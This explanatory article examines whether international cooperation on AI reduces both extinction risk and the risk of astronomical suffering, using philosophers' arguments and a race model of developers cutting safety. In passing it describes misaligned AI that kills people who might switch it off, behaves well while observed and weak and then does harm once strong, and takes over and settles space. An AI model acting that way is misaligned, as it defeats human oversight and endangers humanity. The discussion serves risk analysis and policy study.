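# International cooperation on AI as a way to reduce both extinction risk and the risk of astronomical suffering

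## Extinction, astronomical suffering and the race to build AI

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is joint action by states to control how they and their companies develop the most powerful AI systems. It includes treaties, inspections, shared research projects and crisis hotlines. Since the early 2010s, a small group of philosophers and researchers has argued that such cooperation would guard against both human extinction and a future in which humanity or its machines spread into space and cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. They reason that a race between hostile states makes both outcomes more likely, because rivals take chances with safety when they are in a hurry and build AI for hostile ends when they fear or hate each other.

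Writers on the long-term future often run the two dangers together. Nobody can check the claim about cooperation without first pulling them apart.

### Existential risk and s-risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses the broader term "existential risk" for anything that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life too early, or drastically and permanently reduce what that life could achieve. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with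 good prospects but later loses them permanently. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if the population kept growing.

Bostrom arranges risks on a grid with two axes, scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals at risk, ranging from one person to a region, the whole living population, and all future generations. Severity is how badly each of them would be affected. A stolen car is personal in scope and "endurable" in severity, while a fatal car crash is personal and "crushing". A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are those that would do crushing harm to all, or almost all, future generations. Bostrom also includes, in brackets, a larger scope called "cosmic" and a worse severity called "hellish".

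Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), placed s-risks, or suffering risks, at the extreme of both severity and scope. An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Daniel illustrates the severity with a person tortured for the rest of their life, and with a chicken in a battery cage, whose life is so bad that it would have been better not to bring the chicken into existence. The scope he considers is all sentient life in the universe.

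S-risks and existential risks overlap, but neither class contains the other. A future can be mostly happy and still contain an s-risk. Imagine a population of 10²⁴ beings, of whom 99 per cent are very well off and 1 per cent live in misery. The miserable number 10²², tens of billions of times the number of humans who have ever lived. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a more extreme case, with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or about one in ten billion. Althaus and Gloor count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, since humanity has realised nearly all of its potential. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, then conceded that whether they are depends on what one counts as humanity's full potential.

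People who work on s-risks disagree about how likely they are. Daniel thought them not much less likely than extinction through AI, because they require only superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, meaning minds in computers that can feel, and he saw independent reason to expect both. Anthony DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), judges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These views can both be true, since DiGiovanni's covers only the worst cases, but neither is based on measurement. Philosophers also still dispute whether software could suffer, and if it could not, most of the imagined victims would be unable to suffer.

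### Why the far future matters to optimists and pessimists

Both risks matter so much because the future could be very large. Bostrom cautiously estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. If humans settle space, his lower bound rises to 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or to 10⁵⁴ years of experience if minds can run on computers. He also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would end a history that has barely begun.

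People moved by Parfit's comparison usually hold an upside-focused view, a moral view that in practice gives priority to bringing about very good futures. Many people with this view give happiness and suffering equal weight but believe there is far more happiness to gain than suffering to prevent.

In practice, a downside-focused view gives priority to making very bad futures less likely. Some people hold such a view because they believe that no amount of happiness makes up for intense suffering. Others accept what philosophers call the Asymmetry, which DiGiovanni explains as the principle that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more good than suffering is at best neutral. People who accept this principle would see a galaxy full of misery as a tragedy, but not an empty one. Bostrom's figures matter to them too, as an estimate of how many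 beings could be harmed.

Both camps therefore have reason to consider the very distant future, but they disagree about what to do. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, other good ones to great happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness and suffering one expects, and on what they call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, by one's own values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. People with very different exchange rates can still agree on a measure that makes bad futures less likely and good ones more likely. International cooperation on AI may be such a measure, which is why both camps took an interest in it.

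### Superintelligence, misaligned AI and two kinds of race

Both worries centre on AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, and misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The standard example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. People use resources that it could turn into paperclips and might try to switch it off, so it kills them. Daniel uses the same example to illustrate an s-risk. To study paperclip production, the system might run simulations that contain sentient beings. It might also create worker programs that learn through something like pain, as a human learns not to touch a hot plate.

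Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that tests might not catch such a system in time. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better defences, so a system could behave well while it is weak and under observation, then do great harm once it is strong. The harm could also continue after human extinction. Althaus and Gloor expect nearly any powerful AI to find space settlement useful, whatever its goals, and to create suffering minds along the way if this helps even slightly.

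DiGiovanni argues that solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what humans intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. A perfectly obedient system would carry out a cruel ruler's wishes. It therefore matters who builds advanced AI and how good their relations are with their neighbours.

An AI race is a contest to build more capable AI before rivals do. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, investors and staff. The company that comes second loses money, and a government can license, fine or stop any of the companies. In an AI arms race, states compete for military or strategic advantage, and no authority above them has similar powers.

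Shulman and Armstrong were concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed up the design of their successors. They did not expect drones and similar weapons to upset the balance between great powers, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and those gaps did not let any of them disarm the rest. During an intelligence explosion, a gap of a few months could amount to many generations of technology, which might be enough for the leader to disarm a nuclear rival safely. The winner would get the benefits, while the risk of an accident would fall on all of humanity, so each state has an incentive to run risks that the world as a whole would refuse.

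### Tomasik's argument of 2013

Shulman and Armstrong had already warned of extinction by accident and of permanent totalitarianism under a state that won the race. They thought agreements might be highly beneficial if they averted this. In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the concern about haste into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, estimated a roughly 70 per cent probability that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced, not counting happiness. He gave this estimate in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he began in 2011 and revised until 2019. He advised people who shared his values to focus on making the future better if colonisation happens, rather than on whether it happens. International cooperation on AI fitted that advice, and he argued for it in the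 Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (December 2013).

He began by forecasting that the armed forces of powerful countries would not leave AI in private hands indefinitely, because it threatens national security. At some point the United States military would confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless it was already ahead of them in secret. He granted that the American government as a whole is slow and clumsy with computers, but pointed to the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and to the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

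Government development could then go wrong if officials botched the work because they did not grasp the risks, or if they used AI and robots for totalitarian purposes. Tomasik held that international conflict makes both outcomes worse. The more hostile two countries are, the more willing each is to use AI as a weapon. If the first country to build AI can take over the world, each also has a strong motive to skimp on safety to win.

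Hostility also affects whose interests the finished system serves. Tomasik discusses "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to build an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He expected that in a cold war Americans would object to including the wishes of the Chinese. He thought a pure version of the proposal might correct this by itself, since better-informed Americans would come to care about Chinese interests, but that a cruder procedure such as a vote probably would not.

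From this he concluded that anything that eases hostility between states is valuable for its effect on AI. His list includes better treaties and ways to verify them, stronger international institutions, trade, democracy and moral tolerance. As an extreme example of moral tolerance, he suggested that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race.

Tomasik had reservations about his own case. He suspected that direct technical research on AI safety had higher expected value than work for peace, which already has many supporters. He also considered whether his essay might prompt officials to start an AI arms race, but decided that the danger was small because the idea was already in popular films. Finally, he questioned a standard argument on his side, in which Bostrom proposed that a race hurts safety because rival teams do not share what they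 learn about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they also do not share what they learn about making AI more powerful, which slows everyone down, so the net effect is unclear.

Tomasik's essay is weakest where it links hostility to suffering. He explains how hostility leads to carelessness and totalitarian aims, but he says much less about how either would lead to suffering on a cosmic scale, beyond expecting AI built as a weapon to turn out worse in general.

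### The idea after 2013

For several years, the claim that cooperation serves both goals appeared mostly in passing. Althaus and Gloor wrote in a footnote that measures that increase global stability plausibly improve both humanity's chances of survival and the chances of a good outcome if it does survive. By contrast, they wrote, disaster shelters may make survival more likely but the expected future worse, if the survivors rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races than today's. Daniel spent one sentence of his talk on stronger international cooperation, describing it as a "broad" measure that could indirectly reduce s-risks by making conflicts, one possible source of them, less likely.

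Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, asked whether preventing extinction is good at all, given how badly the future might go. They argued in part that efforts to prevent extinction often promote coordination, peace and stability, and so make the worst outcomes short of extinction less likely, since they expected those outcomes to involve war, violence and arms races. They ranked broad efforts for peace among the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a dystopian future. They also noted that narrowly targeted projects get less attention from others and so may achieve more for the same effort, but that their effect on global stability is smaller and less certain.

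These texts are not independent confirmations of one another, because Tomasik, Althaus, Gloor and Daniel all published through the same institute, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz thank Tomasik, Gloor, Daniel and Shulman for comments or discussions. The texts also rest on plausibility arguments, with no case studies or data on how cooperation between states has affected dangerous technologies.

In more recent work, DiGiovanni still lists promoting stable political institutions among the broad measures against s-risks, but suggests that targeted work, such as designing AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, might be preferable because broad measures change many things at once and can backfire. Strategy scholars have meanwhile argued for cooperation without appealing to astronomical suffering. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating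 because it raises the risks of great power war, losing control over AI and undermining liberal democracy.

### Governments and companies

Tomasik's forecast has not come true so far. As of October 2026, companies build the most capable AI systems, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the leaders, and no government has publicly shown a system that matches theirs. Tomasik had allowed for exceptions if a leap in AI took everyone by surprise, or if developers stayed underground or moved to a haven country out of reach of the great powers. None of these exceptions applies, because the leading companies work openly in the strongest states and advertise their progress.

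He may still prove right, because he set no date and allowed for a milder version in which the government works closely with a company such as Google. He could also cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had written that governments would probably commit more resources than any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

But in the meantime the argument needs revising, because Tomasik treats the hostile party and the developer as the same government. When companies develop AI, rivalry between states makes it more dangerous only to the extent that governments pass the pressure on to those companies, for example through military contracts or by relaxing rules for fear of falling behind. Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry, which would remain even if all states were on good terms. A treaty between governments would therefore remove only part of the pressure unless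 each government also restrained its own companies.

Tomasik thought that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate, and that governments which recognised the problem might be able to impose moratoria on private work. The race in 2026 has elements of both. Several firms compete within the United States and within China, but most of the leading firms are subject to the law of one of those two countries. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier AI development, provided that each can control its own firms and check on the other's.

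## How one measure can improve both survival and the quality of the future

Suppose the United States and China sign such an agreement and it works. Their companies spend longer on safety, and the two governments come to fear each other a little less. Humanity is then more likely to survive, which is most of what people with an upside-focused view care about. People with a downside-focused view can welcome the agreement only if it also improves the futures in which humanity survives, because a higher chance of survival also raises the chance that humanity spreads into space and causes immense suffering there. Simple arithmetic shows how large that improvement must be.

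### A model with two variables

Let e be the probability of extinction and q the conditional s-risk, here the probability of astronomical suffering given that humanity survives. If nobody else causes such suffering once humanity is gone, then

total s-risk = (1 − e) × q

A measure changes e to e′ and q to q′. It lowers total s-risk only if

q′ / q < (1 − e) / (1 − e′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure cuts extinction risk from 10 to 8 per cent. The right-hand side is then 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978, so conditional s-risk (q) has to fall by more than about 2.2 per cent of its value for total s-risk to fall. If q starts at 2 per cent, total s-risk starts at 1.80 per cent. It rises to 1.84 per cent if q stays the same, but falls to 1.75 per cent if the measure also lowers q to 1.9 per cent.

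The required proportional fall in q is (e − e′)/(1 − e′), the extinction risk removed divided by the new probability of survival. When survival is already likely, removing two percentage points of extinction risk requires q to fall by roughly 2 per cent. When extinction is more likely, q must fall further for each percentage point removed. Cutting extinction risk from 60 to 50 per cent, for example, requires q to fall by a fifth.

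Nobody can measure q, let alone detect a fall as small as 2.2 per cent, so the model is more useful for comparing measures. A network of disaster shelters might cut extinction risk by two percentage points without making anyone kinder or wiser, which would raise total s-risk slightly. A measure that achieves the same cut by making governments less hostile has a good chance of lowering total s-risk.

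The published model closest to this one is in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill and Trammell wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They multiply "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Flourishing is measured on a scale where 1 is about the best future one could realistically hope for. In their illustration, Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent, so one extra percentage point of Flourishing does eight times as much good as one extra point of Surviving. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in Flourishing does 36 times as much good as removing 1 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, because the shortfall is 90 percentage points and the risk is 20.

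MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive, so in their model a higher chance of survival is always an improvement. Flourishing weighs happiness against suffering in a single figure, so a future could score well while containing billions of tormented beings. The variable q covers only the risk of such suffering. Survival multiplies that risk as well as the good, so a measure that everyone with an upside-focused view supports can fail the test for everyone else.

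### When a misaligned AI takes humanity's place

The two-variable model assumes that nothing morally important happens after extinction. That is reasonable for an engineered plague, but much less so for a misaligned AI that kills or disempowers humanity and then settles space itself. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, groups human extinction and AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value. This grouping does little harm when estimating how much happiness humanity would lose, but it obscures important differences in how much suffering might follow.

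In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last revised in 2021, Gloor explains why the two cases differ. Biological and nuclear disasters set technology back, possibly for good, whereas superintelligence advances it. A misaligned system would probably settle space and create suffering minds in the process, as he and Althaus had argued. He adds that even a 5 per cent credence that software can suffer matters, because so many minds could exist.

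The model must therefore include three outcomes: extinction that leaves no successor, takeover by a misaligned AI that then settles space, and human survival. Total s-risk is the probability of takeover times the s-risk under takeover, plus the same product for human survival. Again purely as an illustration, suppose the probability of extinction is 2 per cent and that of takeover is 10 per cent, which leaves 88 per cent for human survival, and suppose the s-risk under survival is 2 per cent. Suppose an agreement then cuts the probability of takeover to 8 per cent.

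| S-risk if AI takes over | Total s-risk before (takeover 10%) | Total s-risk after (takeover 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.76% + 0.50% = 2.26% | 1.80% + 0.40% = 2.20% |
| 1% | 1.76% + 0.10% = 1.86% | 1.80% + 0.08% = 1.88% |

Shifting probability from takeover to human survival lowers total s-risk if and only if takeover carries the greater s-risk, and opinions differ on whether it does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that settlement inspired by human values is better than settlement by an AI with arbitrary goals on nearly all moral views. Gloor mostly agrees, because a compassionate superintelligence would accept less efficient machines and coarser simulations to spare its creations pain. But he adds that humans like creating sentient beings, so an AI with human values might fill its worlds with suffering that its makers overlooked, such as that of animals in a nature simulation made for its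 beauty. An AI that almost shares human values might cause even more suffering. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that an AI with alien goals would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, so reducing takeover risk does not by itself guarantee that an agreement lowers s-risk.

An agreement that eases hostility should also lower the s-risk that comes with human survival, since rulers who hate each other are more likely to build AI to threaten and punish. In the unfavourable case, where takeover carries an s-risk of 1 per cent, the s-risk under human survival need only fall from 2 to just under 1.98 per cent to cancel the harm from making takeover less likely. If it falls by a tenth, to 1.8 per cent, total s-risk drops from 1.86 to 1.70 per cent in the unfavourable case and from 2.26 to 2.02 per cent in the favourable one. Even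 in the favourable case, the lower chance of takeover accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.24-point drop. On these numbers, the downside-focused case for cooperation depends mainly on whether it lowers the s-risk of a human-controlled future.

### Gloor's doubts about preventing other kinds of extinction

Gloor gives an example to show why people with downside-focused views pay close attention to conditional s-risk. In the example, life on Earth continues for ever as it is today, with its poverty, disease and factory farms, in 10 per cent of futures, and space settlement leads to astronomical suffering in another 10 per cent. Turning all the futures that resemble today into paradise would prevent less suffering than lowering the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point.

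By this standard, Gloor finds little reason to work against pandemics or nuclear war as causes of extinction. If humanity dies out without a successor, it cannot spread suffering into space. It also cannot relieve suffering elsewhere, but Gloor expects little suffering there because the observable universe looks empty. He does see a benefit from such work in cases where humanity would have survived anyway. In those cases, it prevents the kind of rebuilding that he and Althaus had feared, after which the survivors' descendants might settle space too.

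Gloor estimates that 80 to 93 per cent of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement. He reached this estimate after talking to researchers who had looked into recovery from collapse, but he had not examined it in much detail. A few people would probably survive and their numbers would grow again, and the lack of easily mined fossil fuels would slow progress but not stop it. The delay hardly matters on cosmic timescales. Gloor cites Bostrom's calculation that, for a utilitarian, one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He infers from his estimate that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely, but this figure seems to hold only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain.

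Whether prevention raises or lowers s-risk then depends on how much worse the second civilisation would be. Gloor gives no number for this, but his range implies a break-even point. If 93 per cent of catastrophes end in recovery, prevention lowers s-risk when the rebuilt civilisation is more than 7.5 per cent more likely than ours to cause astronomical suffering. If only 80 per cent do, the break-even point is 25 per cent.

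Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse after recovery. However, a slower and poorer recovery might spread power more evenly, or give people longer to become civilised before they reach dangerous technology. He tentatively concludes that the harm from more settlement outweighs the gain in stability, but admits that new insights could change his mind. Someone could accept his premises, including his fears about the survivors, and still reject this conclusion, because they could easily believe that the survivors' civilisation would be a quarter more dangerous than ours.

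He rates measures that only help survivors rebuild lower, because they make settlement more likely after the catastrophe has already damaged values and institutions. But he is unsure about this, since stockpiled methods for growing food without sunlight might let people rebuild from a higher base, which could be safer than starting from a lower one. He still holds that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk, and that supporting its reduction can be part of a fair compromise with everyone who wants humanity to continue.

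He judges AI quite differently. He considers technical work on alignment roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they give them a lot. He says careful and cooperative AI development, without arms races that lead to rushed designs, would be "exceptionally positive from all perspectives". He also lists international cooperation in general among the measures that might be good on both upside- and downside-focused views.

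Gloor asserts the value of careful, cooperative development more than he argues for it, but the reasoning follows from the rest of his essay. Cooperation on AI works against a danger that itself leads to space settlement, so the main objection to preventing other kinds of extinction has much less force here. Gloor also estimates that a near-ideal settled universe is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of settled futures with far less happiness. In a footnote, he names a highly consequential agreement between leading countries on AI or the climate as one of the few developments that might make him more hopeful. He would thus take a successful agreement as evidence that humanity can solve problems of this kind, apart from the agreement's direct effects.

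### The side effects of preventing extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more favourable towards preventing extinction from causes other than AI. They begin by noting that future people's values might match ours, be unrelated to ours, or be the exact opposite. They think opposite values are by far the least likely, since even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not be specifically opposed to happy beings. Most future harm would then be a side effect, while much of the good would be deliberate, and they expect deliberate effort to achieve more.

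They have less success when they extrapolate from the present. Their rough model of humans and animals spreading through space gives a positive total if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative total if each is weighted by the square root of that number, which makes insects count for more. Partly for this reason, they rely on arguments that depend less on predicting life in space.

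A large epidemic or nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and bring down societies than to kill everyone, so efforts to prevent extinction also prevent many smaller catastrophes. Such a catastrophe could leave states fighting over scarce resources and developing AI in an arms race. It could also interrupt what Brauner and Grosse-Holz see as an unusually promising period of social progress, which might not resume, since nobody quite knows what drives it. They roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of avoiding extinction.

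This estimate applies to a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely, but much less to preventing AI takeover, because a misaligned AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than to leave it in ruins. For AI, the argument about coordination matters more. Most extinction risk comes from technologies that let a single actor start the disaster, on purpose or by mistake, so preventing it requires many actors to be careful at once. Even narrow projects can have wider benefits. Nuclear non-proliferation agreements give states practice in cooperating, and monitoring for dangerous pathogens reduces fear of bioterrorism.

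They then test their conclusion against the most sceptical outlook they can construct, which combines a strong focus on preventing harm with unusual values held with great confidence. Under that outlook, targeted work against extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral", while preventing misaligned AI still looks probably positive. They and Gloor therefore disagree much more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI.

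Survival keeps humanity's options open, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz show with made-up numbers why this "option value" is modest. Some people argue that it must make survival worth securing, because our descendants can stay at home if they discover that settling space would do more harm than good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume even odds that careful reflection would lead us to a view focused on preventing harm, and even odds that good rather than indifferent actors will control the future. On the harm-focused view, settlement is worth −100 under indifferent actors and −10 under good ones. Good actors who came to share that view would not settle space, which would turn the −10 into 0, but indifferent actors would go ahead and the −100 would remain.

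Averaged over both kinds of actor, the option thus improves the harm-focused result only from −55 to −50. In a fuller model, where the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence, option value is 0.07. Gloor likewise objects that if wise and modest people control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Cooperation on AI may preserve options better than survival alone, because it can raise the chance that careful people are in control when the decisions are made.

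Brauner and Grosse-Holz also question whether the universe would stay empty without us, since another species might evolve intelligence on Earth or aliens might arrive. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and give roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. If these civilisations would care less than humans about what matters to us, extinction becomes less attractive even to pessimists. In the two-variable illustration, if extinction left an s-risk of 1 per cent instead of none, q would need to fall by only about 1.1 per cent of its value instead of 2.2 per cent.

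### DiGiovanni's critique

DiGiovanni rejects the claim that reducing extinction risk is robustly good, starting with how Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up happiness and suffering. If the two simply offset each other, then for any world of very happy people there is a supposedly better world containing an even larger number of people who only suffer, plus an enormous number whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni takes it as a reason to consider views on which no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On such views, a mostly happy future can still be a disaster, however strongly our descendants prefer happiness.

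Other objections are empirical. Many people who care about the far future believe that a truly good world needs many things at once. Intense pain, by contrast, is enough to make a world very bad. If so, future people who try to create value may often fail because something is missing, while suffering can occur without any such combination. DiGiovanni also expects the values that spread most successfully to favour spreading life, and more life brings more suffering.

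The possibility that others would settle space if humans went extinct does not persuade DiGiovanni either. On a view that regards human settlement as bad, extinction is worse than survival only if the other settlers would be more than 1/p times as bad as humans, where p is the probability that they come. If that probability is 50 per cent, they would have to be more than twice as bad. They would also start millions or billions of years later and reach less of space.

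Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that future people might relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they cause, assuming they devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse as to the opposite goals. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 at most, which reverses the conclusion if every other figure stays the same. Neither ratio is based on data, so the disagreement mainly shows how little confidence the original estimate deserves.

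The critique is milder on peace and coordination. DiGiovanni accepts that both are good and that work against extinction often promotes them, but sees no reason to promote them indirectly. By the same reasoning, someone who worries about smaller catastrophes should work on those, since the projects that reduce extinction risk most efficiently are unlikely to be the best for that purpose. DiGiovanni considers it promising to prevent the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation, despite some concern that preventing collapse makes space settlement slightly more likely. The critique therefore weakens the case for shelters and vaccines as a way to improve the far future, but has little effect on the case for cooperation between states.

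### Which world a measure saves

So far the arithmetic has assumed that we would learn nothing about humanity's prospects from its narrow escape from extinction. Philip Trammell challenges this assumption in *Which World Gets Saved*. Suppose we do not know whether humans will eventually become entirely peaceful or will always relapse into world wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. A nuclear war is more likely if humans are incurably violent, so preventing one disproportionately saves violent worlds. If those worlds are bad enough, the risk of nuclear war acts as a "fuse" because it could end them before they lead to something worse than extinction.

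MacAskill and Trammell later gave a numerical example. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Average Flourishing is 10 per cent. But if someone's efforts turn out to have averted a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run. Expected Flourishing is then only 1.9 per cent, so averting the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

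The strength of this effect is disputed. Readers of Trammell's essay objected that many wars would begin by accident and so would reveal little about human nature. Trammell granted that preventing nuclear war might then be much like deflecting asteroids. Another reader observed that violent behaviour now is weak evidence about the distant future if people can change. MacAskill and Trammell mention a consideration that points the other way, though on balance they find it less convincing. If computers can in principle yield far more intelligence than they do today, AI takeover is more likely. But the same computers could also support a far richer future, so the worlds saved from takeover might be unusually valuable.

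The same reasoning applies to s-risk and matters a good deal for cooperation. In another invented example, the world is equally likely to be conciliatory or hostile. A conciliatory world has an extinction risk of 2 per cent and a conditional s-risk of 1 per cent, and a hostile world has an extinction risk of 18 per cent and a conditional s-risk of 3 per cent. The average extinction risk is 10 per cent. Shelters remove a fifth of the extinction risk in both kinds of world, while reconciliation lowers the probability of a hostile world from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

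| Measure | Extinction risk | Total s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.72% |
| Shelters | 8% | 1.78% |
| Reconciliation | 8% | 1.54% |

Both measures reduce extinction risk by the same amount, but the shelters increase s-risk while reconciliation reduces it. Nine-tenths of the worlds that the shelters save are hostile, so the shelters add about 50% more s-risk than a model that treats the variables as independent would predict. Reconciliation also changes what kind of world survives. Trammell similarly observed that efforts to widen people's moral concern reduce extinction risk only if they make people better, so they disproportionately save good worlds.

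Agreements between states do not always have this advantage. They are easiest to reach where relations are already good and there is less danger to remove. In the illustration, a treaty that could succeed only in the conciliatory world would eliminate at most one of the ten percentage points of extinction risk. A crisis hotline can prevent war between hostile governments without making them less hostile, in which case it preserves a hostile world, much like the shelters.

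## How a race leads developers to cut safety

The examples above assumed that an agreement would make AI takeover less likely. That can only be true if rivalry makes developers less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model shows how rivalry could have this effect even when every developer understands the danger and would suffer from a disaster as much as its rivals.

### The rules of the race

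Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. The model draws c at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that hits everyone.

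The width of the range, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, that point is enough for the weakest team to overtake the strongest, provided the strongest is careful. If μ is 10, one point rarely changes the outcome.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e now stands for enmity rather than the probability of extinction. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also treat all disasters alike, so their model covers how likely an AI disaster is but not how much suffering would follow.

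### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. If the other team accepts defeat, it can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To win, it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking the leader is therefore worthwhile only if

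s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most Δ/e. If it took more precautions, its rival would gain by taking greater risks and overtaking it. When Δ is at least as large as e, this limit is at least 1, the maximum value of s, so the leader can be completely safe.

This matches the result in the paper, which gives the leader's safety level but not the laggard's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model, and find that the laggard chooses a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e. These choices make the two scores equal. The leader narrowly wins, but would lose if it were even slightly more cautious.

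With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. At e = 0.2, it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. The teams' abilities are the same in all three cases, and only their feelings about losing to each other differ.

At e = 0.5, both teams would be better off if both took every precaution. The leader would still win, its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the laggard's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But neither team can bring this about alone. At e = 1, the laggard gets nothing unless it wins, so it has no reason to want an agreement that makes the race safer. This extreme hostility also makes the race itself more dangerous.

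### More teams and more knowledge

Adding teams makes it more likely that the best two are close together. With n teams, the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). When μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

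These figures assume that every team knows how capable all the others are. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not even know that. The last case is less odd than it sounds, since a developer may know its budget and staff well but have no idea how hard the problem is. Their formulas give these average risks:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
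|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest. A team that knows nothing has a 1/n chance of winning. Giving up a little safety slightly raises that chance, but it also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and every team chooses that level.

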